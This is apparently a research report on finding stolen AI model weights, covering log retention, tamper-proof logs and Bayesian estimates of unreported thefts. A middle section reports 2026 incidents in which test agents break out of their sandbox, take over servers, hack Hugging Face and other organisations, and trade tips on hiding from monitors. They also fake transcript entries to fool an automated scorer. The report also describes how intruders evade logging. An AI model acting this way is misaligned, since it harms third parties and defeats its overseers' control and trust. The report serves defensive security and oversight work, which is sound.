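The retention period is how long an organisation keeps its logs before deleting them. If an intruder stayed longer than that, the records of the earliest days no longer exist. With 90 days of logs, investigators lose the first 303 days of an average BRICKSTORM stay of 393 days, and the first 32 days of a median espionage stay of 122 days.

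The table shows the days lost for several retention periods. The five-year column is for intruders like Volt Typhoon.

| Retention period | Where it applied | Lost from a 122-day stay | Lost from a 393-day stay | Lost from a five-year stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Usual period in the Storm-0558 case | 92 | 363 | 1,796 |
| 90 days | Mandiant's "standard" period | 32 | 303 | 1,736 |
| 180 days | Microsoft's default for standard customers since 2023 | 0 | 213 | 1,646 |
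| 1 year | Minimum for US civilian agencies since May 2026 | 0 | 28 | 1,461 |
| 30 months | Minimum for the same agencies from 2021 to 2026 | 0 | 0 | 913 |

Losing even a small part of the records can matter a lot, because the missing days are always the earliest. The 28 days lost under a one-year retention period would include the day the intruder got in, so the company might not know which weakness to fix.

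Missing logs can also hide the theft itself. Suppose an intruder copied the weights in the first two weeks of a 393-day stay and then waited for the next model. A developer with 90 days of logs would find the intruder but no record of the copying. If the intruder had instead copied a 1 TB model evenly over the whole stay, the logs would show about 230 GB leaving. Investigators might wrongly conclude that the intruder had copied less than a quarter of the model.

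If the developer had kept records for only one year, nobody would have discovered the invented theft. The intruder copied the weights in March 2027, and the engineer noticed the strange entry on 3 April 2028. The developer would have deleted that entry by the end of March 2028, so no reporting deadline would have started.

By Mandiant's 2024 figures, six months of logs would have missed the start of roughly one intrusion in eight, and a year of logs would have missed the start of one in thirteen. The true shares are probably higher, because short logs make intrusions look shorter than they were. Haq's legal summary of joint guidance from CISA and partner agencies reports that identifying an incident can take up to 18 months and that default retention periods are often too short.

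Automatic deletion usually continues after the discovery unless somebody stops it. The security team in the example needed a week to reconstruct the transfer, and would have lost another week of its oldest logs if deletion had kept running. CIRCIA would require companies that report an incident to preserve the relevant data, but this would not restore records they had already deleted.

Mandiant warns that missing logs can force victims of ordinary data theft to disclose a worst case. For a developer that loses weights, the law has almost the opposite effect. New York and Illinois require facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, and missing logs are hardly such facts. A developer with poor records might therefore have less to report than one with good records after the same theft.

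### Machines that send no logs

A long retention period doesn't help if a machine never recorded anything or, like many appliances, never sent its logs to the central store. The company also needs to keep logs from the hypervisor, the software that runs its virtual servers, because an intruder can copy a server's disk from there. Yoder and colleagues published an example in which the management software had logged both the copying of a server and the deletion of the copy 28 minutes later.

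The White House budget office set rules on these questions after SolarWinds. OMB's *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (2021), usually called M-21-31, ranked logs by how useful they were for detecting threats and gave agencies more time to collect the less useful ones. General firewall and remote-access logs were in the most urgent group. But agencies had six more months to start keeping hypervisor logs and detailed connection records from firewalls and VPN gateways, the kinds of systems where the BRICKSTORM intruders later hid.

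Logs that exist can still be of little use. In its Logging Reference Architecture, guidance published in August 2026, CISA warns about data that arrives too late, lacks key details, carries unreliable timestamps or survives only as a summary, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*. Timestamps matter for weights because the evidence comes from several systems. If the storage system's clock is an hour ahead of the firewall's, a read of the weights and the transfer that followed it will seem unconnected or out of order. M-21-31 required agencies to record times to the thousandth of a second.

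Even rules with long retention periods allow some records to be deleted early. M-21-31 required agencies to keep full copies of network traffic for only 72 hours, because the copies take up so much space. Investigators looking back a year would know how much data went from one machine to another, but not what the data was. A developer would have to use a large transfer's timing and size, and the records of who had read the weight files, to infer that it contained the weights.

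### Protecting the evidence from the intruder

An intruder who controls a machine can delete its logs, so they must be copied elsewhere first. If a server sends its logs to a central store once an hour, the intruder has up to an hour to remove the record of the break-in. Mandiant recommends forwarding logs immediately and raising an alarm whenever a machine unexpectedly stops sending them. M-21-31 required both, and also required agencies to limit who could read or change the logs and to back them up promptly, for example on write-once media, which nobody can alter. Agencies also had to store a digital fingerprint of each finished log file, which no longer matches if anyone changes the file.

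Every routine restart also interrupts a server's logs, so the alarm is useful only if software checks each interruption against a list of planned restarts and reports the unexplained ones.

A more skilled intruder might leave the log running and suppress only the entries about the theft, so there would be no interruption. The best protection is to have several systems record the same event, as the storage, key management and network logs should for a theft of weights. If different administrators control these systems, an intruder who tampers with one log creates a mismatch that somebody can find by comparing it with the others.

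The central store needs protection too. Mandiant found that extortion groups now seek out and delete their victims' backups, and it advises companies to keep recovery systems separate from the accounts that run the rest of the network. A log archive would be similarly vulnerable if any senior administrator could erase it.

### Who holds the copy

Forwarding logs to another department protects them from an intruder who has taken over one machine, but not from one who has taken over the company's administrator accounts, or from executives who want the records deleted. Only someone outside the company can hold a copy that neither the intruder nor the executives can delete.

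When a developer rents its computers, the cloud provider already holds some of the evidence. But relying on a supplier has drawbacks. In the Storm-0558 intrusion, Microsoft's customers could examine only the logs that Microsoft had chosen to collect. The large cloud companies also build AI models or invest in developers, so a developer might hesitate to give one of them more information than necessary. Google runs its models on its own cloud, so it is both provider and developer.

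A government agency would be harder for a company to influence. Federal agencies must give their logs to CISA and the FBI on request when they know of or suspect an intrusion, and M-21-31 could require them to do so almost immediately. These rules give the government access without moving the logs. A permanent government archive of every developer's logs would be a valuable target for foreign intelligence services, and the SolarWinds intrusion reached nine federal agencies.

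An independent custodian, such as an audit firm, seems the better choice. It would receive a continuous copy of the logs, keep it for a fixed period and release it to the developer or, under a legal order, to an authority. If the copy stopped arriving, the custodian would notice, which would give the developer a second warning, and it could report the gap to an authority if the developer didn't explain it. But it wouldn't notice missing logs from a machine it didn't know about. Somebody, perhaps the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028, would have to check the developer's list of machines against the machines it actually has.

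### What happened when US agencies tried

US federal civilian agencies have tried to meet a demanding logging standard, M-21-31. It defined four tiers, from "not effective" to "advanced", and required agencies to reach the basic tier by August 2022, the intermediate tier by February 2023 and the advanced tier by August 2023. Agencies had to keep most kinds of log for 12 months in easily searchable storage and then for another 18 months in cheaper storage.

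*Cybersecurity* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined 23 agencies at the final deadline. Three had reached the advanced tier, three were at the basic tier and 17 were still at "not effective". According to Government Executive (2023), the three at the advanced tier were the Small Business Administration, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Agriculture. Agencies told GAO that they lacked staff, had technical difficulties with logging and didn't receive enough information about threats.

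A whole department could get the lowest rating because one component failed to keep one of the most important kinds of log, so the 17 agencies with that rating did not necessarily lack logs. The State Department was among the agencies that missed the final deadline in August 2023. Two months earlier, a rule written by its own staff had exposed Storm-0558, because the department had one useful log and people who checked it.

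Progress since then has been slow, or at least hard to prove. In May 2026 all 19 of GAO's recommendations on logging were still open because the agencies hadn't provided enough evidence to close them. The inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, found that 19 of 55 systems didn't meet even the basic tier more than three years after the deadline (OPM OIG, 2025).

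OMB withdrew the standard on 22 May 2026. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) credited M-21-31 with improving agencies' basic abilities but said that keeping "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility" had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most of them. It gives no cost figure. GAO had noted that an agency might need to buy more storage to improve its logging.

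The memorandum's new minimum is six months of logs that staff can search immediately and one year that they can retrieve with some preparation. The deadlines for complying run from the publication of CISA's guidance, which Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, dates to 20 August. Agencies' plans were therefore due by 18 November 2026, and agencies must reach the new advanced level by 6 July 2027. That level requires only three months of immediately searchable logs, half the memorandum's own minimum.

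The new rules improve on the old ones in some respects. Agencies must collect logs that let them determine how much data an incident affected and what kind, which a developer would also need to know about its weights. They must also measure how many of their machines are covered. At the advanced level, an agency's central inventory must include at least 90% of a system's machines and software, and logs must be available for at least 90% of what is in the inventory. Coverage can therefore be as low as 81%. That may be reasonable for an entire department, but an intruder who knows which machines are in the other 19% will use them.

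Agencies may still have to keep the same logs for the longer period if a separate National Archives records schedule remains in force. The 2026 memorandum reminds agencies that government records schedules still apply, and PUPUWEB's *US National Archives Records Administration Updates Record Retention Rules* reports that the National Archives set a 30-month retention period for cybersecurity logs.

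Cloud logs were a separate problem, because agencies couldn't keep records that their supplier didn't give them. In 2021 Microsoft offered its full logging only with certain licences, though Nextgov's *OMB Provides Tiered Instructions on Logging Requirements in Executive Order* (2021) reported that it had offered government customers a one-year free trial. M-21-31 put Microsoft's advanced audit features in the most urgent group, which agencies were supposed to have by August 2022. The Commerce Department evidently still lacked them when Storm-0558 entered its mailboxes in June 2023. The following month Microsoft announced that customers with standard licences would get more of the detailed logs at no extra charge, and that the default retention period would rise from 90 to 180 days. This change probably gave more organisations usable evidence than two years of M-21-31 deadlines had.

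### A minimum standard for weight stores

An AI developer has an easier task than a government department, because it has to cover only the systems that hold, decrypt or send out its weights. A workable standard would require it to:

- log every read of the weights, every request for a decryption key, every approval of access and all traffic leaving these systems, with no exemption for hypervisors, firewalls, VPN gateways or rented cloud storage;
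- keep these logs in full for 30 months, and keep the records of reads, key requests and approvals, with each machine's daily total of outgoing data, for five years;
- send a copy of each entry off the machine within a minute, and investigate every interruption that a planned restart doesn't explain;
- give an outside custodian a copy that the developer cannot delete or shorten;
- stop all deletion as soon as anyone opens an investigation;
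- test the logs once a year by having an authorised tester move a harmless file the size of a model out of the store, then asking staff who weren't told to work out months later what left, when and where it went;
- tell the custodian about any period for which logs are missing, and treat a theft in that period as something it can't rule out.

Thirty months of records would have covered the intruders' known stays at SolarWinds and NXP and the average BRICKSTORM stay. The five-year period is meant for intruders like Volt Typhoon. A model may be worth little after five years, but the early records could show how an intruder who is still inside got in. A developer that could show it regularly finds test intruders within weeks could justify keeping records for less than 30 months.

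Cost is the most obvious objection, given OMB's experience, but keeping the logs for a weight store would be fairly cheap. If the 143 daily reads from earlier each produced 1,000 log entries of one kilobyte, five years of entries would take up about 260 GB, a quarter of the size of a 1 TB model. Network logs are much larger. If 1,000 servers each recorded ten connections a second at 200 bytes each, 30 months of logs would take up about 158 TB. At $4 per terabyte per month, a plausible price for storage that is slow to read, the full archive would cost around $630 a month, which is very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

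Making logs searchable and paying people to examine them costs more than storing them. According to Help Net Security, CISA's guidance warns that sending every log to one analysis platform becomes costly and fragile as volume grows. It recommends deciding which logs staff must be able to search immediately and which can go to cheaper storage. A developer could keep six months of logs searchable, as US agencies must, and store older ones more cheaply in case an investigation needs them. Staff shortages are harder to solve, and they were the first difficulty agencies described to GAO.

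**Staff privacy.** Five years of records showing who opened which file, and when, give a detailed history of a researcher's working life. European data protection law says that organisations shouldn't keep personal data longer than necessary, and Tech Jacks Solutions notes that logs containing usernames or internet addresses need a documented justification for their retention period. Some intruders are known to have stayed in systems for more than a year, which is a reasonable justification for keeping a weight store's logs for a long time, but not for keeping every employee's browsing history for as long.

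The South Dakota Department of Labor and Regulation's *Logging Fact Sheet*, written for financial institutions, similarly recommends setting retention periods according to the risk to each system, and notes that longer periods often make it easier to establish the scope of an incident. Logging access to weights could affect few people, since RAND's third security level allows at most 100 people any kind of direct access. The custodian could hold codes instead of names while the developer keeps the key that matches them, and the rules could forbid managers from using the logs to judge performance. Employees would still be watched more closely than before. Recordings of whole work sessions are more intrusive than lists of file reads, so a developer should delete the recordings sooner.

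An intruder who reads the logs can learn which accounts have access to the weights, when the security team is busy and which files are decoys, since the logs show that nobody opens them. Poorly designed logs can also contain passwords or customers' messages. CISA's guidance treats the logging system as security-critical because an intruder who takes it over could also prevent detection or corrupt evidence. Storing logs with an outside custodian adds another place to attack.

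The developer can reduce this risk by recording accounts, times and amounts of data but never the data itself. The custodian's system could accept new entries without being able to connect back to the developer, so that breaking into it wouldn't lead to the weights. It could also require two people to approve any release of the logs. Some risk would remain because stolen logs would describe how the weights are guarded, but erased logs could do more harm by leaving the developer unable to establish that it lost a model.

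## What AI developers noticed and missed in 2026

Logs help only if somebody reads and understands them. In 2026 several AI developers learned how well their own staff did this, after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. No employee had told these agents to attack outsiders. The developers could later reconstruct much of what the agents had done, so it is possible to compare the date of each event with the date somebody noticed it.

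### The warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises and switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. It had meant to isolate the test environment from the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes three earlier occasions when its staff had seen part of the problem.

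Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking exercise and learned of the message board, but the staff on call advised that the exercise could continue. Agents had gained administrator access to an internal server on 26 June, and they kept it until 5 July. Late on 4 July, the volume of their traffic made the server unavailable. Responders investigating the outage found an unauthorised user account and other signs that somebody had taken control, and OpenAI took the server offline the same day.

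OpenAI then tightened access to the server, reported the flaw to the server software's maker and let the exercises resume on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't yet know that the message board existed or that the agents' communication was significant.

Agents were on the internet again by 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether the intruder had affected its data.

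OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face intrusion while investigating a break-in to its own infrastructure by agents. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests connected with internal accounts. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and warned Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials, so the two companies were probably investigating the same intrusion. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

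OpenAI traced the attack nine days after it began and 55 days after one of its teams first saw agents online without permission. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no alarm on 19 July. Hugging Face had the name of one of OpenAI's servers in its evidence and might eventually have connected the attack to OpenAI.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. In May, in June and on 5 July, employees noticed something but underestimated it each time. On 27 June they had an innocent explanation, since agents doing hacking exercises can be expected to scan networks. The monitoring tool worked, and nobody had to defeat it. OpenAI has acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

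### Incidents that outsiders found first

Several other incidents became known only because people without access to OpenAI's systems looked for them. Fortune (2026) reported that for about two months, OpenAI's agents left one another messages on DseWiki, a mostly disused German-language wiki for programmers. They made more than 15,000 edits and exchanged tips on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reported roughly 18,000 messages, starting in May. The Nightingale collective, an independent group of researchers, discovered the messages, which anyone could read.

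The same group found that agents had been active on RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realised their own AI was responsible only after the group had found the activity. The Reuters story, which The Straits Times published as *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, also reported that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence in September that agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts as early as 13 May. The agents had also sent the company's servers oddly formatted files, apparently to look for a way in. He and other researchers saw no sign that the attempt succeeded.

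OpenAI had partly disclosed that episode. Its August report said that an agent had used an exposed Hugging Face credential on 13 May, but researchers told Reuters that the probing went beyond what the report described. A spokesperson said OpenAI had disclosed the event and had privately told Hugging Face what Wiedermann-Moeller found. Wiedermann-Moeller identified the activity in September, 111 to 140 days after it took place, depending on the exact date.

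Developers that reviewed their own records found more incidents. The Decoder reported that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's review found that three Claude models had hacked real organisations during evaluations run by outside groups. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) dated the earliest of these evaluations to April. Meta also revealed that its models had reached outside networks, according to CBS News.

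| Event | When it happened | When somebody identified it | Who identified it | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Anthropic, in a review of past evaluations | 30 July |
| Agents probe Hugging Face | 13 May | September | Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller | In part in August, more fully in September |
| Agents use a German wiki as a message board | From May, for about two months | By early September | Nightingale collective | Early September |
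| Agents are active on RubyGems | Reuters gave no date | After OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July | Nightingale collective | By September |
| Agents take control of an internal OpenAI server | 26 June | 5 July | OpenAI, after an outage | August |
| Agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 13 July; traced to OpenAI on 20 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Agents attack OpenAI's own infrastructure | 9–19 July | 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring | August |
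| Agents meddle with US government websites | Summer | By late September | Security researchers, and OpenAI for some of the sites | Late September |

OpenAI's staff were quickest to notice disruptions to their own servers. When agents acted on other people's systems, outsiders usually noticed first. This pattern matters for model weights because exfiltration also involves something leaving the network.

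Outsiders' discovery of the wiki messages doesn't prove that OpenAI hadn't already seen them, because a company can know about an incident and say nothing. There is reporting that OpenAI didn't know only for RubyGems and the government websites. The commentator thezvi quoted a New York Times report that agents had meddled with sites of the Education Department, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission without the company's knowledge. These incidents varied in seriousness. The attempt on the Education Department failed, agents used login details found online to take data from the Census Bureau, and the SEC episode involved sharing public data on a forum.

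The number of known incidents will probably grow. OpenAI said in September that it had notified dozens of third parties, including some run by governments and universities, and would continue as its review went on. thezvi wrote that agents also got into Australian Medicare data, and relayed an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were together examining tens of thousands of potential incidents. OpenAI intends to let each affected organisation decide whether and when to make its case public. A legal researcher cited by thezvi objected that other reporting regimes don't work this way, and that a company could persuade or pay a victim to keep quiet.

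### What the outside investigators could see

On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had invited three outside researchers to examine the Hugging Face attack. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the limits of their access.

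The reviewers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. The original plan was for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Fortune (2026) described the scope as 7 to 13 July.

The researchers agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, mainly about which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they collaborated or hid their actions. They did not examine:

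- the message boards that agents had used during training since May;
- the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July;
- the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and how far its security had failed;
- how OpenAI had investigated the incident and what it planned to change.

Wijk and colleagues still received about 1.2 million entries from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and step-by-step reasoning. They traced a sample of messages to their writers and estimated that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI also let them speak to nine of its researchers in some depth.

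But they couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. They also couldn't run the unreleased model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use that model either. For their first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their published account, although they said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

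Gaps in the records complicated the investigation. The transcripts didn't show when each action took place, so the researchers had to reconstruct approximate times. Most transcripts were missing some activity, partly because systems had restarted. When OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the package server on 6 July, the message board on the old server disappeared, although OpenAI says it preserved that server's storage. There was also so much data that the researchers had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse most of it. Agents running the same model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

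Outsiders have little independent evidence of what a developer noticed. Wijk and colleagues provide independent evidence of what the agents did, but not of why three warnings failed to stop them. The explanation comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which says it used the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. OpenAI had little to gain from inventing its own mistakes, so its admissions are probably reliable, but outsiders can't check whether it left out other warnings.

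METR has argued that a thorough investigation would need more access. According to The Decoder, METR's requests included running all the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents. Members of Congress haven't obtained the underlying records either. In a follow-up letter, US Representative Greg Casar called OpenAI's answer of 31 August insufficient because the company hadn't released the logs he had asked for. Fortune reported that Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the EU.

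### Researchers who broke in and reported it

Human intruders entered OpenAI's systems in the same month. They were three researchers from the security start-up Hacktron, taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Hacktron published its account on 18 September, and Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* summarised it. The researchers began with a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public discussion forum. A second weakness, in the company's login system, let them take over some employees' accounts on ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. One employee's account was connected to the company's private code.

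On 25 July the researchers submitted a harmless change to a private repository to prove they had access, then stopped. They say they didn't study or download OpenAI's code. OpenAI fixed its side of the problem about 14 hours after their report and paid them $6,500. According to India TV's *How 3 Indian-origin researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI systems*, they went from the first lead to internal access in less than 72 hours, while Tom's Hardware wrote that the 72 hours included the repair.

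It remains unclear whether OpenAI's security team had noticed the researchers before they made contact. A spokesperson confirmed the incident to the news agency AFP and thanked the researchers for getting in touch, Mediafax's *Război între AI-uri* reported. Even if nobody had noticed, three days is too short for a fair test of detection. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, victims who discovered an intrusion themselves took a median of nine days to do so.

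The speed of the break-in is more informative. A small team with an authorised version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released the day before, reached OpenAI's private code in a few days. They acted through an employee's account, as the BRICKSTORM intruders did when they copied source code. This was within a week of OpenAI discovering its agents' attack on Hugging Face, when its security staff may have been unusually alert or busy. A spy with the same access would not have reported it. The break-in does not show that the researchers could have reached the weights, which a developer should guard more closely than its code.

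An earlier intruder at OpenAI stole information without announcing it. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, relayed a New York Times report that hackers had copied details about the design of the company's AI technologies from an employee forum. They didn't get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI detected the theft, and executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They chose not to tell the public, who learned of it from the newspaper 15 months later, in July 2024.

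### What the incidents suggest about stolen weights

An agent running in a developer's test environment is already inside the network, with an account and tools that a spy would have to work to get. But it is much easier to catch than an intelligence service, which would work far more quietly. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days on a board that OpenAI didn't shut down until 20 July. Earlier traffic had already knocked out the server.

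The agents made some effort to hide. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts, and at least a fifth of the agents expressed interest in tampering with their records. But the faked entries they found were small tests and easy to spot. In the cases they saw, the agents said they were trying to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had solved their tasks. The agents made no comparable effort to disguise their reasoning. So even with a written record of the intruders' reasoning, the developer took days to understand them, and it will have no comparable record for a human spy.

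There are good reasons not to apply this directly to model weights. OpenAI had deliberately switched off protections in the test environment, and it maintains that its product safeguards would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Strange behaviour is also common in a research environment where thousands of agents try to break into practice targets every day. A weight store has a narrower purpose, so scanning there would have no innocent explanation.

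If each of the 15,000 wiki edits had carried ten kilobytes, they would have totaled 150 megabytes. Copying a 1 TB model moves more than 6,000 times as much data, so security staff who overlooked the edits might well notice the copying, particularly if the thief was in a hurry.

A theft of weights is also harder to discover than these incidents, in which the agents left traces where outsiders could find them. Hugging Face had its own logs and its own reasons to investigate, the wiki was open to anyone, and RubyGems is a public service. A spy who stole weights from one developer would leave outsiders far less to find, so that developer would lack most of the help that OpenAI received in 2026.

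The missed agent incidents are therefore better evidence of how staff respond to alarms than of how well detection equipment works. Staff at a leading developer saw real alarms, accepted an ordinary explanation and let the work continue. The same could happen at a weight store, where reads of the weights are routine. The incidents are much weaker evidence that a developer would miss a large transfer out of a guarded store, since none of them involved such a transfer.

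OpenAI has reacted faster since July. When another model got out of its test environment on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the affected training run (Press Trust of India, September 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*), and it made the episode public by 25 September. Even thezvi, who complained that OpenAI was still slow to disclose its other incidents, thought it was now taking them seriously. By then, however, its staff were looking for escaping agents. A security team that has spent a summer learning to recognise its own models' behaviour may not be any better at detecting a foreign intelligence officer who logs in with an employee's password.

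## What an absence of reports can prove

Suppose an AI developer reports no theft of its model weights for a year. Either nobody stole them, or somebody did and the theft never led to a report. A regulator can't tell which from the lack of a report alone, but it can calculate the probability that a theft occurred if it first estimates p, the chance that somebody steals the weights in a given year, and q, the chance that a theft leads to a report (the reporting probability). Nobody has measured p or q for AI developers, so the values in these calculations are invented.

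### The chance of a theft in a silent year

Consider 1,000 company-years, where a company-year is one developer over one year. If p is 0.1, thieves steal the weights in 100 of them. If q is 0.9, developers report 90 of those thefts and the regulator never hears of the other 10. The regulator therefore receives no report in 910 company-years, 900 without a theft and 10 with one, so a theft occurred in about 1.1% of the company-years without a report.

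If q is 0.2, developers report only 20 of the 100 thefts. That leaves 980 years without a report, and somebody stole the weights in 80 of them (8.2%).

The same reasoning works for any values. The chance that a year brings a theft but no report is p(1 − q), and the chance that it brings no report at all is 1 − pq. The chance of a theft in a silent year is the ratio of the two:

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

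The regulator can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to interpret a year without reports. Before the year began, the regulator put the chance of a theft at 10%. A year without reports lowers that to about 1.1% if reporting is good, but only to 8.2% if reporting is poor.

| Reporting probability | Chance of a theft in a silent year, if p is 1% | If p is 10% | If p is 50% |
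|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 5.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.8% | 8.2% | 44.4% |
| 0.004 | 1.0% | 10.0% | 49.9% |

The starting estimate of how often thefts occur matters as much as the reporting rate. If a developer has a theft every other year on average and reports nine in ten, a year without a report still leaves a 9.1% chance that a theft occurred. The chance is slightly lower, at 8.2%, for a developer that has a theft once in ten years and reports only one in five.

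Weak security probably raises the chance of a theft in a given year (p) and lowers the chance that a theft is detected and reported (q), because a developer that is easy to steal from is also less likely to notice. Suppose a careful developer has p = 0.02 and q = 0.6, and a careless one has p = 0.2 and q = 0.1. If the regulator receives no report from either for a year, the chance that a theft occurred is 0.8% for the careful developer and 18.4% for the careless one.

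### How a reporting probability of 0.2 comes about

The reporting probability q can be as low as 0.2 even if everyone is competent and honest. Suppose a developer notices half of all thefts and confirms in 80% of those cases that the weights left its systems. Suppose also that half of the confirmed thefts meet the legal definition of a reportable incident. If the developer always files a report when the law requires one, q is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. If all three steps had the same success rate, that rate would have to be about 97% for q to reach 0.9.

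A law requiring developers to report every theft of weights would raise q, the probability that a theft is reported, from 0.2 to 0.4. The chance that a theft occurred in a year without reports would then fall from 8.2% to 6.3%. If developers could also always establish what a detected intruder took, q would reach 0.5 and the chance would fall to 5.3%. A reporting law could not lower it further, because nobody noticed the remaining thefts.

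The death-or-injury condition in the laws of California, New York and Illinois makes q very small. Suppose one established theft in 100 injures somebody and the developer finds out. Then q is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.004, and a year without reports lowers the chance of a theft from 10% to 9.96%. Even if a developer noticed and understood every theft, q would be only 0.01, and a year without reports would lower the chance only to 9.9%. A regulator in these states can learn almost nothing about thefts from a lack of reports.

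Vets use a similar chain of steps to estimate whether a country would notice an outbreak. *Quantification of the sensitivity of early detection surveillance* gives an example for foot-and-mouth disease on small cattle farms in North Africa. Vets from Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia put the chance that a sick animal shows visible signs at 95%, that the farmer sees them at 95%, that the farmer calls a vet at 70%, and that the vet suspects the disease and takes a sample at 100%. Multiplied together, these give a 63% chance that a sick animal is sampled, before the sample reaches a laboratory. The vets gave these numbers as general impressions at a workshop, and a regulator's first estimates for stolen weights would be no better founded.

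In the cattle example, the weakest step is the farmer's decision to call somebody. For stolen weights, the weakest step is more likely to be noticing the theft, since copying a file doesn't change the original. An infection also spreads, which gives the farmer more sick animals to notice, whereas a thief only needs to copy a model once.

Veterinary authorities call the chance of detecting an infection that is present "surveillance sensitivity". According to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, they use it to estimate the probability that a population is free from a disease. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants* applies Bayes' theorem to a disease of sheep and goats in Georgia and Armenia, excluding areas where nobody took samples. A regulator that followed this example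 would make no claim about a developer until somebody had tested how well the developer detects intruders.

### Ten silent years

For a given rate of intrusions, a long period without reports is evidence that reporting works poorly. Suppose a regulator receives no reports over ten company-years, for instance from five developers over two years, and each developer's yearly chance of an intrusion, p, is 0.1. If the chance that an intrusion is reported, q, is 0.9, the probability of no reports is 0.91¹⁰, or 0.39. If q is 0.2, it is 0.98¹⁰, or 0.82. A regulator that began by thinking these two values of q equally probable should now give the lower one about a 68% chance.

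That is weak evidence against the reporting system. It would take about 40 company-years without a report to make the poor value 20 times as well supported as the good one, and that figure holds only if the regulator was right about p.

The assumed value of p, the yearly chance that thieves succeed at a given company, may well be wrong. If they succeed only once in a hundred company-years, a company has a 91% chance of going ten years without a report, even with excellent reporting. The expected number of reports depends only on the product of p and q, where q is the chance that a theft is reported. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.2, or p is 0.02 and q is 1, a regulator would expect two reports per 100 company-years. But in the first case there would be eight more thefts that it never heard about, and in the second there would be none. Counting reports for longer would give a better estimate of the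 product but would not separate p from q.

Let p be the chance that a developer's weights are stolen in a given year, and q the chance that a theft is reported. At the 95% confidence level, ten company-years without a report rule out a value of pq above 0.26. If q is 0.9, p is no more than about 0.29. If q is 0.2, the absence of reports sets no limit on p, because even if every developer lost its weights every year, there would be an 11% chance of ten company-years without a report.

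For weights, the chance of a theft at any time in the period matters more than the chance in a single year, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. If the chance of theft in each company-year (p) is 0.1 and thefts are independent from year to year, there is a 65% chance of at least one theft in ten company-years. If the chance that a theft is reported (q) is 0.9, having no reports over the whole period lowers this to about 10%. If q is 0.2, it lowers it only to 57%, so a theft would still be more likely than not.

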